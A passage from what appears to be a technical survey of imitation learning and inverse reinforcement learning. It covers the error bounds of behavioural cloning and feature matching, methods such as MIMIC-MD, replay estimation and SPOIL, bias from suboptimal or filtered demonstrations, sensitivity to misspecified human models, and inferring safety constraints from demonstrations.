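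This policy is in state 1 for only 45% of its runs. It loses 0.05 per step, or 4.95 of the 49.5 that the demonstrator earns. The general formula for the loss is about H/(2√N), so a task of 1,000 steps would lose about 50. (The published proof assumes a more extreme split, which for N = 100 is at least 70 to 30 and occurs in about one data set in 25,000. But 55 to 45 is enough, and a split at least that uneven towards state 2 occurs 18% of the time.)

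### Why the errors don't cancel

An imbalance in the other direction doesn't increase the reward. If only 45 recordings are in state 2, the learner would have to be there less than half the time to match them. No available action achieves that, so the learner copies the demonstrator and earns the same reward. A smaller imbalance towards state 2 has a partial effect. With 52 recordings there, the best-matching policy takes the wrong action in 40% of the runs that start in state 2.

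Over all possible data sets, the recorded share of state 2 averages exactly 50%, but the learned policy's share averages 51.6%. The average loss is about 1.6. The estimate has no bias, and the demonstrator behaves optimally, so there is no demonstrator gap either. The noise turns into a bias in the learned policy because the learner can choose only among policies that exist.

Unlike truncation bias, this loss shrinks as recordings are added. With 10,000 recordings and a tenth of the runs still starting in state 2, the average loss falls to about 0.2. The sign of the loss depends on the reward. If state 2 were the rewarded state, the same deviation would be an improvement, but then the demonstrator would not be optimal, because no deviation from an optimal demonstrator can raise the expected reward.

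Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, describe the same problem for a learner that only has to match the probability p of one particular state. It can mix a policy that makes the state as likely as possible with one that makes it as unlikely as possible. If these policies reach the state with probabilities "high" and "low", the share of runs that should use the high policy is

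α = (p − low)/(high − low).

For state 2 in the two-state task, "low" is 0.50 and "high" is 0.55. A recorded frequency of 0.52 gives α = 0.4, and one of 0.48 gives α = −0.4, which isn't a possible share. Replacing negative shares with 0 makes the error one-sided. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by estimating "low" and "high" from the recordings too, even though the learner could compute both exactly. Their estimates always give an α between 0 and 1, and the average error is at most of order 1/N, however late in the run the state comes. The method works for only one state at a time, and they left open whether a single policy could do the same for all states at once.

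### Where cloning does worse than matching

Behavioural cloning loses nothing in the two-state task as long as at least one recording starts in state 2, which is almost certain with 100 recordings. But it does badly on some other tasks. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) construct one such task with S states. In each ordinary state, one good action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a random ordinary state. Every other action leads to a dead end with no reward.

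At any step, the demonstrator's action is missing from the recordings with probability at most about S/N. The clone has to guess there, and a wrong guess loses all the remaining rewards, which is H/2 on average. Over H steps, the expected loss is therefore of order SH²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the expected loss from cloning a deterministic demonstrator is at most of this order. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better without knowing the dynamics, even if the learner can practise the task for N runs and ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it meets.

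A matching learner that knows the dynamics avoids the dead end because that state never appears in the recordings. Its loss is at most of order H√(S/N), since the recorded state frequencies have a total error of about √(S/N) at each of the H steps. The two-state task shows that this dependence on H and N can't be improved for exact matching. Cloning's bound is worse for long tasks, but quadrupling the number of recordings divides it by four, while only halving the bound for matching.

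Training both learners and keeping the better policy doesn't combine these advantages. Swamy and colleagues point out that if a coin toss decides whether a run takes place in the two-state task or the one with the dead end, both methods incur their typical losses.

### MIMIC-MD

The 2020 paper's algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the demonstrator where its action is in the recordings and uses matching elsewhere. It assumes a deterministic demonstrator, a list of states short enough to enumerate, and exact knowledge of the dynamics and the starting distribution. It has five steps:

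1. Split the recordings at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Consider only policies that take the demonstrator's action in every state that half A covers at that time step.
3. For each of these policies, use the dynamics to compute how often it reaches each state-action pair after passing through at least one state that A doesn't cover.
4. Count how often the demonstrator does this in half B.
5. Choose the policy with the smallest total difference between the computed and counted frequencies.

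While a run stays in covered states, the learner and the demonstrator act identically, so there is nothing to estimate. Sampling noise comes only from runs that leave these states. The algorithm counts these runs in half B because no recording in A leaves the states that A covers, so the count in A would always be zero. In the two-state task with 100 recordings, there is a 99.5% chance that half A contains a start in state 2, in which case the learner has to take the right action there.

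The demonstrator meets an uncovered state within the first t steps with probability of order St/N. Using N recordings to estimate how a total probability m is spread over S states gives an error of about √(Sm/N). With m = St/N, the error at step t is about S√t/N, and summing over H steps gives a loss of order SH^(3/2)/N. The plain matching bound still applies when it is smaller.

The following figures are for H = 100, where no loss can exceed 100. They leave out constants and the number of states, so they show how the bounds compare but don't predict losses.

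| Recordings | Cloning, H²/N | Matching, H/√N | MIMIC-MD, smaller of H^(3/2)/N and H/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Ignoring constants, MIMIC-MD's bound is smaller than matching's once N exceeds H, and cloning's is smaller than matching's only once N exceeds H², which is 10,000 here. With 400 recordings, MIMIC-MD's bound is half of matching's and a tenth of cloning's.

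Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that a program can find MIMIC-MD's policy efficiently, and that no method achieves a better order than H^(3/2)/N on all tasks with three or more states, provided N is at least 6H. In their hard example, the demonstrator visits one state with probability about 1/N at each step. From that state, the demonstrator moves to either a rewarded or an unrewarded state, and its choice can differ between time steps. About 37% of these choices don't appear in any recording. Each missing choice changes the probability of the rewarded state by about 1/N, and t of these changes add up like coin tosses, to an uncertainty of about √t/N. Summing over the run gives H^(3/2)/N.

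An optimal demonstrator would always choose the rewarded state, so the example would no longer be hard. In that case, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that loses only about H/N, up to logarithmic factors. For a demonstrator that acts at random, the 2020 paper's best bound with known dynamics is no better than its bound for cloning, because seeing an action once isn't enough to tell how often the demonstrator takes it.

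### Replay estimation

Swamy and colleagues carry the idea over to tasks with too many states to list. Their method, replay estimation, improves µ̂ and leaves the matching algorithm unchanged:

1. Split the recordings into two parts, A and B, and train a clone on A.
2. Assign each state a confidence between 0 and 1 that the clone acts as the demonstrator would there.
3. Run the clone many times in a simulator. Multiply the features at each step by P, the product of all the confidences in the run so far.
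4. Multiply the features in part B by 1 − P and average them.
5. Add the two averages and use the sum as µ̂.

The estimate relies entirely on the clone if confidence is full everywhere, and is the plain average of part B if there is no confidence anywhere. The product is necessary because a run can reach a familiar state through a mistake, and the demonstrator might have reached that state less often or not at all.

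Suppose that 94% of the demonstrator's runs have passed only through known states by some time step, and that a feature is on at that step in half of these runs and half of the others. With 200 recordings, the raw average has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Replay estimation uses the simulator to estimate the contribution of the 94% and, if it splits the recordings evenly, estimates the contribution of the other 6% from 100 recordings. Its standard error is 1.7 points, not counting simulation noise, which shrinks with more simulated runs.

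This estimate is still unbiased if the simulator is exact and the clone is always right where its confidence is positive. (A simpler version stops each simulated run when it leaves the known states and adds the run to the demonstrations, which overrepresents the known states.) Bias appears when the clone is confidently wrong. Ignoring constants, Swamy and colleagues bound its effect on the learned policy's loss by H² times the average confidence-weighted probability of a wrong action. For H = 100, an error rate of 0.1% at full confidence gives a bound of 10. More recordings can reduce this bias by improving the clone, but they don't correct a faulty simulator. Unlike Boularias and Chaib-Draa's bootstrapping, replay estimation doesn't assume that the demonstrator acts optimally in unrecorded states.

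Under demanding conditions, the bound for replay estimation is the bound for matching times √(cloning bound / H). For H = 100 and N = 400, this is 5 × √(25/100) = 2.5, the same as for MIMIC-MD. The conditions require that few states lie close to the boundary between two actions, and that the recordings determine the parameters of the demonstrator's policy, which takes more than predicting its actions well.

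### Simulated robots that walk and hop

Swamy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, Walker and Hopper, in tasks of about 1,000 steps. They used 6, 12 or 18 demonstrations and 100 simulated runs of the clone. The best confidence measure came from training five clones and taking the largest difference between any two clones' actions. Each result is an average over five training runs.

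With 12 demonstrations on Walker, all versions of replay estimation nearly reached the demonstrator's score, while plain matching made little progress. This task is almost deterministic, so there was little randomness in the transitions to average out. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the random starting states were enough for the method to help. Replay estimation also outperformed plain matching when they added noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for Walker and 0.1 for Hopper. After first publishing these results, they tuned the matching baseline further and fixed bugs in their own code. In the noisy tasks, the baseline's scores rose and replay estimation's fell, but replay estimation remained clearly ahead.

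In another test, the demonstrator always started from rest, but the learners started with a tiny random velocity (σ = 10⁻⁷). The clone's performance dropped considerably, and both matching and replay estimation did better.

The bounds don't explain these gains. For H = 1,000 and N = 12, H^(3/2)/N is about 2,600 and H/√N is about 290, so plain matching already has the smaller bound. Swamy and colleagues measured the learned policies' scores, not the error in µ̂. The 100 extra runs may also have helped by making it easier to train the network that compares the learner with the demonstrator.

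### When the learner can't do what the demonstrator does

All these guarantees assume that the learner could reproduce the demonstrator's policy if it knew that policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. A robot may have shorter limbs than the person it imitates, or lack information that the person has. Even with a perfect µ̂, it can then at best approximate the person's behaviour. This error is separate from sampling noise, estimation bias and the demonstrator gap, and more recordings don't reduce it.

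They first give an algorithm, STILE, for a finite list of candidate policies with known dynamics. It finds the feature that best distinguishes each pair of candidates, then picks the policy whose largest discrepancy from the recordings on any of these features is smallest. If D is the total absolute difference between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and that of the closest candidate, the loss is at most 3D/(1 − γ) plus a noise term that shrinks as 1/√N. For D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the part that doesn't shrink with N is at most 3, out of a possible 100. The noise term grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in Abbeel and Ng's bound for driving features. But 1,000 candidates form almost a million ordered pairs, so the method is impractical for neural networks.

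A practical method has to search for good policies, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result that this can take exponentially many queries if nothing restricts the task. Existing algorithms shorten the search by starting practice runs in states from the demonstrations, but this can waste effort if the learner can't reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point.

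Their second algorithm, GUITAR, can also start practice runs in states from other recordings, made by a policy the learner can execute. When practice starts from the demonstrator's states and demonstrations are unlimited, they show that the learner's limitations add at most Hε to the loss. Here ε is the gap, in those states, between how much the best possible actions can improve on a policy and how much the learner's own options can, for the worst combination of policy and reward. Since no loss can exceed H, this bound is informative only when ε is below 1.

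In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route. Of the methods with access to the environment, only GUITAR found another way to the goal. It also learned faster than the alternatives when the time limit was too short for the learner to reach the second half of the maze, and when the learner's limbs and joints differed from the demonstrator's. But the additional states in these experiments came from the best policy the learner could execute, and a designer who already had recordings of that policy could often imitate it directly.

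### Comparing actions in the same recorded states

Another way to avoid copying an accidental imbalance is to compare the learner with the demonstrator only in the recorded states. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) does this with an algorithm called SPOIL. SPOIL doesn't need the dynamics, a simulator, or a learner that can represent the demonstrator's policy, but it assumes that the long-run value of each action, under any policy, is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action.

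Let Q(s, a) be a candidate for these action values. For n recorded state-action pairs, SPOIL uses the objective

L̂(π, Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Q(sᵢ, π) ],

where Q(sᵢ, π) is the average value of the actions that the learner's policy π takes in state sᵢ. In each round, one part of the program picks the Q that makes the demonstrator's actions look best compared with the learner's. Another part then raises the learner's probability of actions with a high Q. At the end, the program returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

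Because Q is a weighted sum of features, this is a form of feature matching, but both averages are taken over the same states. A learner that takes the demonstrator's action in every recorded state of the two-state task has L̂ = 0, whether the split is 50 to 50 or 55 to 45, so it can't improve the match by taking the wrong action.

L̂ is unbiased for any Q and π fixed in advance. But the program chooses both using the data, so being unbiased for each fixed pair isn't enough. Moulin and colleagues therefore bound the largest error over all candidate Q. Their guarantee includes twice this error, plus a term for the rounds in which the policy is still improving.

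Keeping the loss in total discounted reward within ε requires on the order of d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε requires four times as many. If the action values can be nonlinear, the requirement grows as 1/ε⁴, and halving ε requires 16 times as many.

These bounds require far more samples when the dynamics are unknown. For d = 15, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the linear formula gives 15 million samples, while Abbeel and Ng's bound, which assumes known dynamics, gives 1,500. However, the features in Abbeel and Ng's bound describe rewards, not action values, and both figures leave out constants and logarithms. On standard benchmarks, a neural-network version of SPOIL did better than behavioural cloning and about as well as the leading alternatives.

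## Learning from a driver who drives badly

A learner that matches µ_D exactly, with no sampling noise or estimation bias, can still crash into other cars because the demonstrator did. Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator that resembled Abbeel and Ng's. Their "bad" driver went at the slowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road, while their "fast" driver went at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. They compared the projection algorithm with their own multiplicative-weights method, which they also ran without a demonstrator.

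| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast driver | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the fast driver | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad driver | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad driver | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the bad driver | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

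The projection algorithm performed as guaranteed. The faults in its driving were due entirely to the demonstrator gap, and more recordings of the bad driver would only have made the estimates of 2.23 and 8.0 more precise. The multiplicative-weights learner drove well, but its results in the table are the same with the bad driver as with no driver, so its good driving can't have come from the recordings.

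### A game against an unknown reward

The simulator has three features. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1. Higher values are better for all three. The features' unknown weights in the true reward are non-negative and add up to 1.

In Syed and Schapire's game, the learner picks a policy ψ, which may be a mixture, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

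v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·µ(ψ) − w·µ_D].

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the demonstrator is smallest. The learner therefore tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

The game value, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, the value is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent chooses the reward first, the learner can respond with the best policy for that reward, which earns at least as much as the demonstrator. With enough recordings and rounds, the algorithm's output is worth at least the demonstrator's value plus v*, minus a tolerance ε.

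Suppose the simulator runs at ten steps per second, as Abbeel and Ng's did, and each event lasts one step. The bad driver then touches a car in 22.3% of steps and is on the grass in 80%, which gives average features of 0.39 for collisions, 0.10 for the road and 0.50 for speed. A learner that drives at medium speed without incidents averages 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. These are higher by 0.11, 0.40 and 0.25, so the learner earns at least 0.11 more per step than the bad driver under any permitted weights. Driving faster wouldn't raise this minimum, because it comes from the collision feature.

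For the fast driver, v* is zero. Nobody can exceed the top speed or leave the road less often than never, so the smallest lead can't be positive. The fast driver's own policy already achieves this value, and the theorem therefore doesn't promise the drop from 1.1 collisions to 0.5. The drop probably comes from the way the algorithm searches:

1. Give all features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
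3. Multiply each weight by a factor below 1, which is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the demonstrator on that feature. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and return a mixture that picks each round's policy with equal probability.

The collision weight starts at a third and shrinks gradually, so many policies in the mixture have a reason to avoid other cars.

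The learner hit more cars after watching the fast driver than after watching the bad one. The bad driver did nothing worth matching, but the learner could match the fast driver's speed only by taking risks.

### Knowing which features are good

The improvement depends on knowing the sign of each feature. A designer who is unsure of the signs can add a negated copy of each feature, but a lead of 0.11 on the collision feature then becomes a deficit of 0.11 on its negated copy, and the opponent puts all the weight there. The learner can avoid a deficit only by matching the demonstrator on every feature, so v* is zero and the method reproduces the bad driver's 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events, as the projection algorithm does.

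The designer can also do this for a single feature. Adding only the negation of speed would keep the learner at the bad driver's slow speed but still let it avoid collisions.

Assuming the wrong sign for a feature's weight is worse than treating the sign as unknown. If speed is harmful because the road runs past a school, the medium-speed learner does worse on that feature than the bad driver did. The guarantee doesn't cover this loss, because it assumes that no true weight is negative.

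### Random errors, repeated mistakes and missing runs

A noisy demonstrator makes errors at random but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value), and a larger β means fewer errors. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time. Feature matching also copies the errors made the other 27% of the time, because they are part of µ_D rather than sampling noise. A program that fits a reward under the Boltzmann model can do better than the demonstrator by inferring the preferred action from the action frequencies and always taking it.

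A systematically mistaken demonstrator repeats the same error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. A program that models errors as purely random could infer that they were aiming for a spot closer to the middle, and more recordings would make that inference look more certain.

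Selecting which demonstrations to use, as with the filtered taxi trips, causes an estimation bias rather than a demonstrator gap, although the resulting policy can look as if it was learned from a bad demonstrator.

### Keeping only the successful trips

Suppose a driver makes 10,000 trips and overtakes on a blind bend in half of them. Of these 5,000 trips, 500 end in a crash and the other 4,500 arrive on time. The 5,000 cautious trips never end in a crash, but only half arrive on time. An engineer who wants good demonstrations keeps the 7,000 trips that arrived on time.

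| | All trips | Kept trips |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a blind overtake | 50% | 64% |
| Trips that end in a crash | 5% | 0% |
| Crashes per blind overtake | 10% | 0% |

The filter makes the habit look safer and more common than it is. With no crashes in 4,500 overtakes, a standard 95% upper limit on the risk of crashing per overtake would be about 0.07%, although the true risk is 10%. No policy can overtake on 64% of trips and never crash. The policy with the closest feature expectations overtakes on just under 64% of trips and crashes on 6.4% of all trips, so the learner crashes more often than the driver it learned from.

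A maximum entropy fit produces the same behaviour, but its weights never converge, as with the truncated constant feature. The weight on overtaking keeps rising and the weight on crashes keeps falling. Reweighting the kept trips, which corrected the hallway estimate, can't help here because the filter removes every trip with a crash.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analysed the same error in programs that learn which actions tend to precede a desired outcome. In their example, the data contain three actions in equal numbers. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One of the two gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. Of the runs with a reward of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from this gamble. A program that imitates these runs gets an average reward of ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17, however much data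 it has.

The remedy is to sort runs by what the agent controls instead of by how they turned out. A neural network groups the runs so that a run's group gives no information about luck, and each run then gets its group's average return as its label. On the gambling task this method earned the full 1.0, while the best result from selecting on returns was −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048 the scores were 0.81 and 0.57. In the blind-bend example, an engineer could safely keep only the trips without a blind overtake, because those trips would correctly show that cautious driving arrives late half the time.

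Real driving data have a similar gap, because the standard data sets contain almost no collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. Given dashcam footage from just before real accidents, the models often generated a future in which the collision never happened. The researchers then trained a new model on both ordinary driving and accident videos. It predicted imminent collisions more faithfully and seldom predicted collisions in routine driving.

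Selection doesn't explain all of this gap. The people who record such data resolve most conflicts before they become dangerous, so a low collision rate may describe their driving correctly. The recordings don't show what happens when a driver fails to brake. Accident videos would add this, but the mixture would be useless for estimating feature expectations, since about 40% of the original training clips show a crash.

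### How accurate a model of the demonstrator has to be

If the demonstrator's errors follow a known pattern, a program can account for them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches: researchers can add known human biases to the model by hand or try to learn the model from data. Neither will produce a perfect model, so it matters how much a small error in it distorts the inferred reward.

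Hong and colleagues studied tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They proved that for any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, yet the squared error in the fitted reward is more than half of the largest possible. This demonstrator's probabilities differ from the model's only in narrow spikes at the exact actions in the recordings. The spikes contain almost no probability, but the fit depends only on them. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

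The reassuring result bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by

(2/c) × (average divergence between the demonstrator and the model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this assumption.

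The bound can be very loose. For example, if there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the demonstrator plans with γ = 0.95 while the model assumes 0.99, the bound on the divergence is 640, which is more than the divergence could ever be in such a task.

The experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning the game. In all these simulations, small differences between the assumed model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. For the human players, Hong and colleagues trained a clone on the pooled recordings and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone. The reward error fell as the model got closer to the clone.

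These tests were fairly easy. Each had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. The test with human data also approached a model that the researchers already had, which someone trying to learn an unknown reward would not have.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring the error as a distance between parameters. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for turning left are very close by that measure, but the best behaviour under one is the opposite of the best behaviour under the other. They instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, a good reward can't be guaranteed under the usual models after even an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy, because a small change can reverse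 a weak preference. For example, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 goes left 50.25% of the time if the reward for left is 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if right has that reward instead.

They prove similar results for an incorrect discount factor and incorrect transition probabilities, however small the mistake. For the discount factor, the argument uses a known way to change a reward without changing behaviour, which is to assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel along a run, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. If the learner assumes γ′ instead of γ, (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) is left over. With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.98 and Φ = 1,000 in one state, the learner's reward is off by 10 whenever the agent enters that state. The error can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be any size. *Partial Identifiability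 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends these results to a wide class of behavioural models.

An incorrect β, by contrast, does not change the ranking of policies. If the true β is 1 and the program assumes 2, it infers value differences half as large as the real ones, but their order stays the same. Knowing what a noisy demonstrator is trying to plan for is therefore more important than knowing how noisy the demonstrator is.

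The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for all possible rewards, including those with very large Φ. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and they test rewards with a single parameter. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set contains the true reward. Using a short list of features restricts the set in this way, but again we can't tell from the recordings whether it contains the true reward.

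### Other demonstrators and prior beliefs

Some methods use more information about the demonstrator or the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal demonstrator with several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. For each weaker demonstrator, the method uses a known upper limit ξ on how much worse that demonstrator performs.

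In their two-state example, the optimal demonstrator takes action A₁ and the weaker one takes A₂. The optimal choice implies that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂, and the limit on how much worse the weaker demonstrator does implies that the difference is at most ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, the limit rules out 81% of the pairs of rewards that the optimal choice left possible. A weaker demonstrator helps only if it acts differently from the optimal one and does almost as well. The bad driver would contribute almost nothing, because the limit would have to be very loose. Adding a weaker demonstrator also makes the set of possible rewards statistically harder to estimate, and the method still needs the optimal demonstrator.

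Demonstrators can also be careful about some features and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that collects ordinary demonstrations, then asks for more and directs the person's attention to features the first ones left unclear. The robot fits one reward to both sets but assumes a separate level of care for each feature in each set. It doesn't treat carelessness about a feature as evidence that the feature is unimportant. The researchers set the levels of care using simulated human feedback, so those levels may not be right for real people.

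Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, combine the demonstrations with a prior guess ĉ about the costs of each action. Their program looks for costs c that minimize

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's total cost under c − the lowest possible total cost under c).

The bracket is small if the demonstrator looks nearly optimal under c. A larger α gives the guess more weight, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary apprenticeship learning. The test case was a shop that can stock up to 15 units. The demonstrator acts as if storage were far more expensive than it is, and so keeps too little stock.

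| | Cost per unit ordered | Cost per unit held | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the demonstrator acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned values, α = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels. This match is mostly due to the guess, whose three numbers had absolute errors totalling 3.5, compared with 3.1 for the learned values. The learned holding cost is further from the true value than the guess was, because the demonstrator's mistake raised it.

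When Junca and Leiva used the true costs as the guess, a larger α brought the learned costs closer to the true ones. When they distorted the guess and used an optimal demonstrator, the error grew with the distortion. The best α therefore depends on whether the guess or the demonstrator is further from the truth, and they leave open how to choose α.

### Whether errors can be separated from preferences

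All these methods add something that isn't in the recordings, such as the signs of the features, a model of the errors, a limit on the errors or a guess about the costs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The recordings show the behaviour but not the reward or the planner that produced it.

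At least three explanations fit the bad driver perfectly. The driver may want collisions and be good at causing them, may want to avoid collisions but always choose the worst action for avoiding them, or may want nothing in particular and just drive this way. Watching the driver on other roads may not show which explanation is right, because each can also account for the driving there. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Whatever policy a program then adopts, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

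Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not pick out the one people find reasonable. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so "wants collisions and is competent" is about as simple as "hates collisions and is perfectly incompetent". They also argue that the reasonable explanation, with its long list of human biases, is more complex than the absurd ones. As they acknowledge, this depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest, but choosing that language would itself be an assumption about people.

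Hong and colleagues show that a better model of the demonstrator can lead to a better reward. Their optimism is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the model can't come from the demonstrator's behaviour alone. The model could also draw on psychology, or on people's judgements of one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that these judgements often agree, and take this as a sign that people share the necessary assumptions.

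Researchers have more recently studied how much a program can learn from weaker assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who is still learning, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An average over the whole recording would mix the early experiments with the later preferences. They assume only that the demonstrator's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. Under this assumption, when there is only one state, a program that always recommends the demonstrator's previous choice loses at most slightly more in total than the demonstrator does.

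They also prove that no program can reliably learn more than the best action under this assumption. For example, someone who ends up watching only thrillers may like comedies almost as much or not at all. To recover the values of the other options, they assume that the person becomes a Boltzmann chooser with a known β. The person then keeps watching some comedies, and how often they do so shows how much less they value comedies than thrillers. But in the one-state case, any long-run mix of choices that includes every option fits a Boltzmann chooser with some reward, so those frequencies can't show that the Boltzmann assumption is wrong.

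## Inferring safety limits from demonstrations

Recovering everything a driver values requires strong assumptions about the driver, but a designer may need to know only the limits that careful drivers keep to. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer such limits from demonstrators with different goals. For example, drivers may turn in different directions and differ in how much they like speed, but all obey the same rules. The method uses the demonstrators' feature expectations to define a set of policies that count as safe.

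### A safe set built from feature expectations

Lindner and colleagues use constrained Markov decision processes, which add costs with limits to the usual model. Each cost j is a sum of features with weights vⱼ, so its expected discounted total under a policy π is vⱼ·µ(π). A policy is safe if this total is at most the limit Lⱼ for every cost. The limits apply to averages, so a safe policy can still cause harm on some runs.

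Suppose k demonstrators are all safe, with feature expectations µ₁ to µₖ. Take a policy whose µ is a weighted average of theirs, with weights λᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then for every cost j,

vⱼ·µ(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ (vⱼ·µᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ Lⱼ = Lⱼ.

The policy is therefore safe too. The proof doesn't use the values of vⱼ or Lⱼ, so they can be unknown, and the demonstrators only have to drive safely, not well. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the demonstrators' points. A program computes the faces of the hull and passes them as linear constraints to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the best policy for a new task.

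For example, suppose three drivers exceed the speed limit on 18%, 6% and 2% of steps and drive too close to other cars on 4%, 15% and 3%. A policy with 10% speeding and 8% tailgating lies inside the triangle between them, so it is safe. A policy with 18% and 15% lies outside, even though one driver sped that often and another tailgated that often. The true rule might limit the sum of the two percentages to 22%, which all three drivers obey and this policy breaks. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull can't safely be enlarged without further assumptions. The hull also excludes a policy that never speeds or tailgates, because the method uses no prior information that these features are bad.

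Learning a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adding it to each new task's reward can fail even with perfect data. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and each may be chosen at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each with probability one half. A reward that makes this policy optimal must be equal for A and B, but then always choosing A is optimal too. With equal rewards, a maximum entropy learner would choose each action half the time, but it would choose B more often than is safe if a new task made B more rewarding.

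The hull contains the best safe policy only if the demonstrators are varied enough. If each demonstrator is optimal for a randomly drawn reward and the true safe set has ten corners, the theorem requires about 1,060 demonstrators to keep the chance of any loss to at most 5%.

### What remains of the guarantee when µ is estimated

With recordings in place of exact feature expectations, the corners of the hull move. If every estimate overstates every cost by at most ε, the same proof gives vⱼ·µ(π) ≤ Lⱼ + ε. For q limits and a failure probability δ, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with

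M ≥ ln(qk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

complete recordings from each demonstrator, provided that each cost is between 0 and 1 per step.

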